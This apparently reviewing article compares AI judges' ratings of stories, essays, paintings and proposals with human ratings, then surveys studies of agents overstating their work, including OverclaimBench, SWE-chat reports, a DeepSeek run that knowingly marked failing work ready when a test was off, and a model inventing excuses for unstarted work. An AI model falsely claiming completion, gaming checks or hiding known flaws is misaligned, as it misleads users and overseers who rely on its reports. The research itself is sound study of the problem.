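Tutone and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation, to measure whether the judge and the volunteers liked the same stories, which averages don't show. When there are no ties, a tau of 0.23 means that two raters order 61.5% of story pairs the same way, and a tau of zero means that they do so for half. For the human stories, tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Tau can't be calculated for the creativity of the AI stories because the judge gave every one of them a 5.

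The judge's creativity ratings also seem to measure something different from the volunteers'. The volunteers' creativity ratings correlated with their ratings of novelty, originality, surprise and value. The judge's correlated most strongly with its ratings of elaboration and not at all with its ratings of surprise.

The human ratings have weaknesses too. Each story received only 2.2 ratings on average, and Tutone and colleagues do not report how much the volunteers agreed. About 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had produced the Italian versions of the human stories. Many volunteers may therefore have read the human stories in Gemini's wording, which could have made the human and AI stories harder to tell apart.

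### Why subtracting points does not repair the scores

If the volunteers are the target raters, the judge overstated the creativity of the AI stories by an average of 1.73 points. Subtracting 1.73 from its scores would give every AI story a 3.27 and bring the average signed error to zero. The adjusted ratings would meet the formal definition of calibration, but like a forecast that gives every story a 60% chance of winning, they wouldn't distinguish better stories from worse ones. The 3.27 comes entirely from the volunteers' ratings, so it would be wrong for a better or worse batch of stories.

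The subtraction also doesn't separate stories that the judge scored equally. Suppose readers rate one story 1.5 and another 4.5, but the judge gives both a 5. Both get 3.27 after the correction. Any other formula applied only to the judge's scores, including one that stretches or bends the scale, would also give the two stories equal scores.

The judge's scores for the human stories contain a little more information. With whole-number scores and a maximum of 5, an average of 4.90 means that at least about 90% of the scores were 5s. If 90 of 100 stories got a 5 and the other ten got a 4, the two stories would have different scores in only 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 18%.

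A model may still be able to detect differences in quality that its scores don't reflect. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models judge 150 Chinese paintings. When the small model Qwen3-VL-8B scored each painting separately, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' scores. A ranking computed from all its pairwise comparisons had a correlation of 0.64. Comparing every pair takes 1,225 comparisons for 50 paintings, but only 45 for a user's ten drafts.

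Comparisons rank drafts but cannot show whether the best one is good. Zhao and colleagues dealt with the same problem in their human data. They ordered the paintings by the experts' preferences, then used a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to set which positions in that order counted as a 2, a 3 or a 4. A developer could do the same with a handful of stories that editors have already rated.

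### How well one more person would have done

Uto's formula for one further rater shows how well another person would probably have predicted the same panel.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two doctoral students in computer science to score 50 lines of poetry, 50 very simple children's stories and 50 solutions to practical puzzles. A version of GPT-4o scored the same items with the same rubrics. The last column shows the result of applying Uto's formula to the students' agreement.

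| Task | The two students with each other | The model with their average | Expected for a third student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of poetry | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Children's stories | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Puzzle solutions | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The model probably did worse than a third student would have on all three tasks, and the gap was widest for stories. Padmakumar and colleagues consider the agreement good enough to use the model as a judge. That is reasonable for their purpose of comparing writing systems, because they averaged over 250 outputs per task and many errors on single outputs cancel out in an average that large, but the model's rating of any one story is less reliable.

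People often agree much less about literary writing. In Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (*CLIN*, 2026), five graduate students rated 200 short Persian texts, many only a sentence long, on a scale from 1 to 3. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the same texts. The table shows the models' average correlation with the students' mean rating, next to the estimated correlation for a sixth student.

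| Quality | Reliability of the five students' mean | Expected for a sixth student | Models, human texts | Models, GPT-3.5 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Creativity | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

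The estimates for a sixth student are probably somewhat too low, because this measure of reliability also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Even so, they suggest that another student might have done no better than the models' correlation of 0.34 for creativity. The models predicted the students' average originality ratings well, but on attractiveness they fell far short of even this low human standard.

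More elaborate methods did not consistently beat a single good judge. Modarres and colleagues tried giving a model examples with human scores, taking majority votes among three models, and having three models debate their scores. The models' ratings were also unstable. When they paraphrased the fluency question, Claude's new ratings correlated with its old ones at only 0.33, and ratings that inconsistent cannot closely match those of any other rater.

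Disagreement among the volunteers may also explain the tau of 0.23 for creativity in Tutone's experiment, which would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35 if the scores were roughly normal. If the volunteers agreed no better than the Persian students, one more volunteer would have reached about 0.22. The tau of 0.01 for surprise is harder to explain this way, because the volunteers' ratings of surprise would have to be almost pure noise.

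For paintings, the strongest models did about as well as an expert. Zhao and colleagues had 15 specialists in Chinese painting from fine-arts academies rate the works, five for each of three kinds of painting. Two specialists' ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, so a sixth specialist's ratings would correlate with a panel's scores at roughly 0.74 to 0.79. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.75 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.70, while GPT-5.4-Mini reached 0.53 and the small open model InternVL3.5-8B reached 0.26. Some general models can therefore judge about as well as an expert, at least for work in a long tradition with explicit standards.

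### Qualities that a rubric can nearly count

People and models agree best when quality consists largely of specific features they can identify. Padmakumar's rubric for poetry gives points for following the instruction, such as ending the line on a word that rhymes with "remain". In one puzzle, the goal is to keep diving goggles from fogging up, and the bottle of hand soap is empty. Any careful reader can see why a solution that uses the soap fails.

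Elaboration, the amount of detail in a text, was also the quality on which Tutone's judge and volunteers agreed most. Modarres and colleagues found that they could predict students' ratings of it without a judge model, by counting the different words in each text and leaving out common ones such as "the". The count had a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings, about twice the models' average. Predicting this rating well is therefore weak evidence that a model understands literature.

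The same pattern appears in student essays. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's marks with those of two university English writing tutors, who had five and eight years of experience. The tutors marked 96 short argumentative essays between them, including 24 that both marked.

| What they marked | The two tutors with each other | The model with the tutors |
|---|---|---|
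| Language use | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Organisation | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Content | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Total score | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The model agreed with the tutors most about language and least about content. It agreed with them more on the total than on any single criterion, probably because marks that were too high on one criterion often offset marks that were too low on another. A simpler method that did not mark each criterion separately reached 0.76 on the total.

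These figures bear more directly on calibration than correlations do. The two columns use different measures, and the one for the model, quadratic weighted kappa, falls when one rater is more generous than the other. If both sets of scores are equally spread, it equals

κ = 2ρ / (2 + d²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets and d is the difference between their averages, in standard deviations. A model with a correlation of 0.9 that marks one standard deviation too high gets a kappa of only 0.6. A judge that gives everything a 5 gets a kappa of zero. With a kappa of 0.88, the model's average could differ from the tutors' by at most about half a standard deviation, even if its scores correlated perfectly with theirs. The model's total scores were therefore close to the tutors' in both level and order.

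### The range of quality in the test

It is easier to rank a good painting above a bad one than to rank two good ones. Zhao and colleagues chose paintings from three levels of quality, good, medium and poor, so their correlations describe a wide range of work. Suppose that someone repeats the test on a narrower selection, in which the spread of the experts' scores is u times as large. If the model makes errors of the same size as before, a correlation of r becomes

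r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If the paintings varied half as much in quality, a correlation of 0.75 would fall to 0.49, even if the model judged each painting as well as before. Ten drafts by one model for one prompt are usually much more alike than 150 paintings by different artists, so a high correlation on a varied test set does not show that the model can choose the best of its own drafts.

All 96 essays in Bai's study were revisions of four originals that had scored about 60 out of 100. The revisions were by 48 university students, some of whom had much more help than others. Much of the variation in quality probably came from how thoroughly each student revised. A model and a tutor may agree on that more easily than on which of 96 unrelated essays makes the best argument.

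Agreement can be higher when the research proposals being compared are unevenly matched. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) used judge models to compare AI-written proposals with reference proposals based on research funded by the US National Science Foundation. Two researchers, one with more than 5 years of experience and the other with more than 15, checked the judges. On 15 pairs that both assessed, they agreed about likely impact in 12 cases (80%) and about originality in 13 (87%).

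SciJudge, a model trained to predict which research will attract more citations, matched 77% of the researchers' judgments of impact. GPT-5.1 matched 72% of those of originality. Each figure is based on about 60 judgments pooled from both researchers, who had assessed some of the same pairs. The human figures are even less certain, since agreement in 12 of 15 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 96%.

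Many of these pairs were probably easy. In the full test, SciJudge chose the reference over a proposal by Qwen3-8B in more than 99% of pairs, over one by GPT-4.1 in 96%, and over one by the system that Kargupta and colleagues trained in 70%. If the three systems appeared equally often in the human check, someone who always chose the reference without reading anything would have matched SciJudge about 89% of the time. The researchers' 77% may partly reflect how easy it was to choose the reference. That figure also excludes pairs that a researcher called a tie, which are likely to be the hardest.

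A model judge can fail completely when the papers are closer in research quality. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) compared 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from ICLR 2024, an AI conference. The two groups were matched on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation, so the remaining difference should mostly have been in the ideas. The judge gave the accepted papers an average score of 2.84 and the rejected papers 2.85. Acceptance is an imperfect sign of a creative idea, but the reviewers had read the papers as specialists, and the judge's scores did not reflect their decisions.

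The judge did better on two other tasks in the same study. It gave human-written plots an average score of 2.69 and model-written plots 2.02. It gave unconventional solutions to practical problems an average of 3.02 and conventional ones 2.60. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, these differences imply an AUROC of about 0.76 for plots and 0.62 for solutions, compared with 0.49 for papers, where 0.5 is guessing. These results come from the best set-up that Lu and colleagues found. Six graduate students who compared 30 pairs from each task agreed with the creativity labels only 73% of the time.

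This judge preferred the human plots, while Tutone's judge preferred the AI stories. The human plots in Lu and colleagues' study included film synopses, whereas Tutone's human stories came from users of an internet forum. Tutone also used newer models to write the AI stories. Whether a judge model prefers human or AI writing depends on which humans and which models wrote it.

### Who the human raters are

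Experts do not always agree with each other more than untrained raters do. Two computer science students agreed more closely about lines of poetry (0.78) than two specialists in Chinese painting typically did about paintings (0.62). The students followed a rubric with points for each requirement, while the specialists had to judge qualities such as artistic conception. High agreement among untrained raters may only mean that they share an obvious standard, so a model whose ratings match theirs will not necessarily match an editor's.

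Experts also use rating scales very differently. Among the painting specialists, individual average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%, though the specialists did not all rate the same paintings. A self-rating that matched the most generous specialist's rating would be far too high by the strictest specialist's standards. When the specialists chose between two paintings, their rankings correlated at 0.74. If a model has to predict the judgments of a few people with different rating habits, it can therefore probably predict which work they will prefer more reliably than the scores they will give.

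The choice of human standard can also change how good a model looks. After Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on its own comparisons, its scores correlated at 0.71 with a combination of the experts' preferences and ratings, but the same scores correlated at only 0.62 with the plain average of the ratings. Some of a model's apparent error can be noise in the human ratings.

The raters of stories, poems and Persian texts in these studies were volunteers and students, not professional writers. Modarres and colleagues cite a 2023 study led by Tuhin Chakrabarty, in which models' stories did substantially worse than professionals' stories on tests of creativity. Models and people agreed only weakly on several aspects of creativity in that study. They also cite LitBench, a creative writing benchmark on which models trained to judge such writing outperformed general models that had received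 no examples. This suggests that general models could judge fiction better, but a model that predicts readers' preferences better might not predict an editor's better.

### Predicting experts' ratings of one's own text

None of these studies asked a model to predict how experts would rate its own writing. Tutone's judge wrote none of the stories, and the seven models in the Persian study rated texts by people and by the older GPT-3.5.

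The study of research proposals comes closest. GPT-5.1 wrote the reference proposals from summaries and results of the funded projects, then judged whether competing proposals were more original. It preferred its own text to Qwen3-8B's in about 97% of pairs, to GPT-4.1's in 88%, and to the newly trained system's in 44%. Much of this preference may be justified, because GPT-5.1 had the projects' results and the other models were given only a title.

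The researchers disagreed with GPT-5.1 in about 28% of their judgments. Kargupta and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5.1 had chosen its own text in those cases, so their results cannot show whether it favored its own text more than was justified. GPT-5.1 also judged originality itself rather than predicting the researchers' judgments.

Students had revised half of the full set of essays with feedback from a language model, and a language model then marked the essays. If it overrated essays that followed a model's advice, the agreement figures for all the essays together might not show it. Comparing the model's marks with the tutors' separately for essays with and without such feedback would show whether this happened.

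The Persian study gives some reason to expect lower accuracy on model-written text. The models' average correlation with the students fell from 0.34 on human texts to 0.20 on GPT-3.5's texts for creativity, and from 0.20 to 0.09 for emotion. It hardly changed for originality and elaboration. The drops may have occurred only because GPT-3.5's texts resembled one another more, which would lower the correlation, as in the example with the paintings. A model rating its own stories would face the same difficulty.

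With correlations this low, a calibrated model's ratings can vary only slightly. If editors' average ratings of its stories have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and its forecasts correlate with those ratings at 0.20, about 95% of the forecasts must lie between 5.6 and 6.4. The editors would rate roughly one story in forty at 8 or higher, but the calibrated model could almost never forecast an 8, because it could not tell which stories would get those ratings.

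## Observations of agents reporting on their own work

The experiments described so far asked models to rate their work, but users rarely ask for ratings. A model working as an agent, which carries out a long task by opening files, running commands and reading the results, usually finishes with a summary of what it did. Busy users may read little else, so the summary serves as a self-rating, even though it seldom contains a number.

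### Work that looks better than it is

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents he used, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often stopped before finishing a large task and then reported it as complete. Their summaries listed many accomplishments and left out the unfinished parts or mentioned them so briefly that a reader could miss them. He almost never saw an agent say that it was unsure whether it had done a good job. The problems were worst on difficult tasks that no program could check. His impression is that AIs are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well.

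In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that its operations could run asynchronously and stop partway through. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran only the old code. The agent's summary presented keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it had not.

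In another case, agents built a set of multi-step questions that gave away part of the solution. An agent displayed a neat sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, but it pointed out the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

These answers suggest that the models already had the information they needed to give a truthful report. But asking a model about issues also implies that there are some. Greenblatt once asked an agent to look for issues where there were none, and it kept asking him which one he meant. In a small experiment in 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 never disputed a user's false complaint that they had copied examples from a test set. Admissions of problems therefore have to be checked against the work, as do claims of success.

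Asking a model to check its work doesn't always expose problems, either. A reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* quotes the physicist Matthew Schwartz, who used Claude to write a paper. When he asked Claude to double-check, it found no more errors, although it had dropped part of the uncertainty from a plot and smoothed the curve to make it look better.

Greenblatt found that a separate copy of the model assessed the work more accurately, which fits the earlier finding that models rate patches more generously in the conversation that produced them. But the agent's own write-up can mislead a reviewer. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that the agent had achieved results it had not, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the agent cheated accomplished less but looked better, so reviewers' ratings could correlate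 poorly with real progress. He estimated that reviewers and specially written instructions solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. Someone who pastes finished work into a new conversation for rating should therefore leave out the agent's description of it.

This is one expert's account of two models, on tasks he chose near the limit of their abilities. Greenblatt acknowledges that his way of using agents makes the problems more common and easier to see. He gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but expected them to persist where even experts often disagree about the quality of the work. One user commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported that Opus 4.7, released days after the post, was already less likely to do only part of a task.

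### Why an agent might oversell its work

Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking. He thinks it comes mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, because graders often can't tell whether a hard-to-check attempt succeeded.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for work that looks finished and h points for an honest report that part of it is missing. If the grader detects a false claim of completion with probability d and then gives nothing, the false claim earns 1 − d on average. It pays better than honesty whenever

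1 − d > h

If admitting the work is unfinished earns half a point and a false claim of success has a probability d of 0.3 of being detected, the false claim earns 0.7 on average and the admission 0.5. Finishing the work earns 1 − c, where c is the reward lost to the extra time and the risk of failure, so it beats the false claim only if c is smaller than d. Good tests push d towards 1 for a program, but someone grading an essay has much less evidence. The same training could therefore teach a model to finish its programs but overstate the quality of its essays.

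*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) adds a second possible cause. If the training tasks are so easy that a model always does the work it reports, the rewards never distinguish finishing from claiming to have finished. The difference between the two would appear only later, on longer tasks.

Employees of AI companies disputed how serious this is. In the replies to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one argued that the models follow learned habits, don't plan to deceive anyone, and generally admit their mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed. Other readers pointed out that people in large organisations also exaggerate their work, for similar reasons.

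Lack of ability is a rival explanation. Wei Dai distinguished an AI that doesn't try hard from one that tries and makes innocent mistakes, and suggested that the second could be the more serious problem because it is harder to notice. Both kinds of AI would hand over flawed work with a confident summary. Greenblatt accepts that many of his examples could be either. The difference matters for training because rewarding honesty cannot make a model report a flaw it cannot see.

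Researchers tested these explanations by changing what an agent believed about later checks. They asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing its appearance, and to mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. The automatic test for both requirements was off. In one run, the model met the time limit by changing the chart's colouring, but still marked the work as ready. The researchers restarted this run many times from just before that decision. Telling the model that the test was back on eliminated the cheating, while telling it that the test was still off had little effect, a difference that inability can't explain. However, the model had knowingly cheated in this way in only 2 of 77 runs.

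In a different run, the timings were unreliable, and the model convinced itself that the chart would be fast enough on a quieter machine. This time, telling the model that the test was back on did not help. It marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 restarts without the notice and in 55 of 57 with it. In 38 of 100 restarts, it also reported a benchmark result that it had never obtained, though its written reasoning contained no plan to deceive. So a model can make the same false claim because it expects no check or because it has convinced itself that the claim is true.

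The most direct evidence of misreporting came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. After it had taken shortcuts on a task, researchers asked it whether the task was fully complete and correct. On one task, the model acknowledged a problem in its private reasoning 92% of the time but in its reply only 33% of the time. On a second task, the figures were 62% and 15%. Its replies were less truthful than its private assessments, though the tasks were artificial and the researchers asked only about runs with shortcuts.

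Another proposal for measuring apparent-success-seeking is to score the same work twice, once with a measure the agent can game and once with one it can't. The gap between the scores is like a signed error, with the work's apparent quality in place of a stated rating. In a first trial, which did not measure this gap, a researcher asked four models to write new examples for a spam filter's instructions. Qwen3-coder copied messages from the filter's test set in 15 of 20 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11 of 20, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Only 2 of the 26 replies with copied messages disclosed the copying.

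### Reports from everyday programming and research

A random sample of real reports avoids some of the selection in Greenblatt's account. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the record of the agent's earlier work. In 162 reports (37%, or about 33% to 42% allowing for sampling error alone), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so this is not a rate of false claims.

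A separate analysis covered cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. Of 339 such claims, 69% overstated the success of the task. Resolving a case took 4.3 more user messages on average and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The analysis leaves out false claims that users didn't notice, so it probably underrepresents subtler overstatements.

The researchers also used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that read each report alongside the record of the work preceding it. On 419 of the sampled reports, its macro-F1 score (the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) was 93%. A recent model can therefore usually spot an unsupported claim when asked to compare the report with the record.

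Research agents can mislead without inventing anything. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and without it, little of the claimed improvement remained. Choosing the draft that a model rates highest overstates quality in the same way. *Beyond fabrication* also notes that MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases it inspected.

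### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues designed OverclaimBench to measure false reports under controlled conditions. They gave agents five tasks: a security audit, a review of computing infrastructure, a decision on whether to release software, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next round of work. Each task involved 100 to 519 files, few enough to fit all at once in the context windows of the proprietary models tested. The prompts asked the agents to describe what their review had covered.

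The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. If an agent missed any file, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified its report by whether the agent admitted the gap, omitted it, or falsely claimed a full review. Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and false claims misleading.

The study ran eight proprietary models and four open ones, usually 100 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 40 runs because it refused the three jobs that involved code. Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading.

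Based on the published counts, at most 47% of the agents' claims of a full review were true. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 409. Even if they claimed a full review in all 366 of those complete runs, only 366 of 775 claims would have been true. The last column gives this upper limit for each model.

| Model | Reviews that missed a file | Misleading reports among these | Highest possible share of true claims |
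|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 95% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 90% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 96% | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 67% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 85% | 44% |
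| Qwen3.8 27B | 57% | 82% | 51% |

Grok 4.6 has the highest limit because it seldom claimed a full review. It usually did not mention the gap, an omission that would not show up if only false statements were counted.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The misses came mainly from unread evidence, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the evidence, and only 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), probably because many of them were checking the proofs, where defects were harder to find. But their users knew that the review was incomplete.

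Smyth and colleagues also tested six of the models with subagents, helper agents that each take part of the job, either required or prohibited. With subagents, the models reported 69.6% of the defects instead of 49.9%. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. The remaining gaps may also have been smaller and easier to overlook, so the higher share among incomplete reviews doesn't show that delegation made the models less honest.

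Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones, so the 67.9% and 80.4% shouldn't be taken as rates for ordinary work. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the comparison between developers may be unfair to Anthropic. The high rates across all twelve models are better evidence that the problem isn't limited to one observer or one company.

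### Developers' own measurements

Developers have started to measure this behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion. Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without checking them, according to its card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

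OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. This suggests that learning to admit failure on an impossible task may not carry over to a long but feasible one. There was no version of GPT-5.6 without the training for comparison, so the training may still have had some effect.

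Greenblatt argues that system cards can give too favourable an impression. He saw worse behaviour from Opus 4.5 and 4.6 than Anthropic's cards had led him to expect. He suggests that the company's tests may not cover the hardest uses, that it may have tuned its models to those tests, and that it has a commercial incentive to understate problems.

The cards do contain some unflattering cases. A reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* quotes one from the Opus 4.7 card, in which a version of Claude Mythos Preview had never started part of its task. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. The examples came from various versions of the model, so they don't show how often the released version behaves this way.

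### Honesty about actions and honesty about quality

OverclaimBench tests claims that can be disproved using a log of the agent's actions. Suppose an agent checks 240 proofs and reports, "I read every proof, and the appendix is ready to publish." The benchmark covers the first kind of claim but not the second, which only a mathematician can settle.

A log may not be enough to test even a model's claim that it checked something. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to sign off. In some runs, the model approved the proof and said it had checked the argument line by line, but its description of the proof replaced the faulty step with a correct one. The log shows that the model received the file, but not how carefully it examined the argument.

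The log is even less informative for stories and essays, because it can record that an agent revised every chapter but not whether the revisions improved the book. OverclaimBench's 80.4% therefore can't be converted into a signed error for self-ratings. Its categories also detect only overstatement, since an agent that read every file but said it had skipped some would still count as having touched them all.

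To measure how honestly agents report the quality of their work, researchers would need to compare the agents' summaries with independent ratings of the work. One group could read only each summary and guess what score a panel will give the work, while the panel scores the work without seeing the summary. If the readers guess 8.2 on average and the panel gives 6.5, the summaries overstate quality by 1.7 points. The readers should be new to the agent, because people who know it exaggerates would guess lower, making the overstatement look smaller than it is.

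## Experiments in training models to predict their own ratings

Training can teach an agent to oversell its work if graders reward claims of success that they can't check. A developer could instead have a model rate its own work and reward the model when the rating proves accurate. Researchers first tried this on questions with known answers.

### Confidence in answers that a program can check

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer a question, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence between 0 and 1. The model earned one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

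The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so it often had to guess. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only right answers. Calibration error is the average gap, across ten bands of confidence, between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

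| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Calibration error elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model trained to supply the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

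Rewarding only right answers made the model more accurate, but left its stated confidence no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than one point. On the other six datasets, its calibration error was about half that of the untrained model, but still large at 21 points. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question from these less familiar datasets, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%.

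Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the analysis of uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 when it skipped the analysis.

Reinforcement learning can damage calibration when the reward ignores confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that this training keeps raising the probability of whichever output scores slightly better, until the model is almost certain of it. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs, instead matches the model's probabilities to how often each output occurs in the examples. On seven tasks with known answers, supervised fine-tuning reduced the average calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, while two methods that reward preferred outputs made the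 model's confidence less reliable.

The examples should come from the model itself. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on the original solutions to a set of school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%.

### Training self-ratings of open-ended answers

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* combines reinforcement learning with supervised training to improve models' ratings of their own open-ended answers. The method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), trains a model to predict how GPT-5.4 will score the model's answer on five attributes, each from 0 to 9. GPT-5.4 doesn't see the model's predictions.

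Training alternates between two phases. In the reinforcement learning phase, the model earns

reward = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − MAE/9)²

Here q is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. MAE is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's five self-scores and the judge's. The complexity and verbosity scores affect only MAE, because a more complex or longer answer isn't always better. If a program can't read the self-scores, the reward is −1 however good the answer is.

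Suppose the model gives itself 8, 8, 8, 5 and 5, and the judge gives 7, 6, 8, 4 and 5. The errors are 1, 2, 0, 1 and 0, so the MAE is 0.8. The judge's first three scores average 7, so q = 7/9, or about 0.78. The reward is then

0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8/9)² = 0.54 + 0.25 = 0.79

Perfect self-scores would have raised it to 0.84. If the judge's three quality scores had each been one point higher, with the same errors in the self-scores, it would have been 0.87, so the model has a strong incentive to improve the answer as well as the prediction.

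In the distillation phase, the researchers take answers the model has just written, replace its self-scores with the judge's, and use supervised training to teach it to produce the judge's scores. They choose examples evenly across attributes and score levels, because most answers get middling scores and a random selection would contain few very good or very bad ones.

In this phase, only the tokens (pieces of text) that contain the scores contribute to the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This is meant to correct the self-ratings without changing how the model writes. If the loss covered the whole response, the model would also learn to reproduce every selected answer, including the bad ones deliberately included. The five correct scores also give the model more information than the single reward for the whole response.

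### Results with three judges

The researchers applied SEE to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. They used 160 prompts from HelpSteer2, a set of requests and answers that people have scored on the same five attributes. For comparison, they adapted RLCR to open-ended answers by running the reinforcement learning phase alone on about 5,000 prompts. The table gives the average of (1 − MAE/9)², where 1 is perfect agreement with the judge.

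| Test prompts | Judge | Before training | Adapted RLCR | SEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | GPT-5.4 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 |
| HelpSteer2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.585 | 0.621 | 0.670 |
| HelpSteer2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.651 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-5.4 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-5.4 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| WildBench | GPT-5.4 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |

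On HelpSteer2, the rise from 0.632 to 0.731 means the typical error fell from about 1.8 points to about 1.3. SEE also improved agreement with Claude and Gemini, which were not used in training, so the model did not just learn to match GPT-5.4. Llama-3-8B-Base, from another model family, improved from 0.501 to 0.749 on HelpSteer2.

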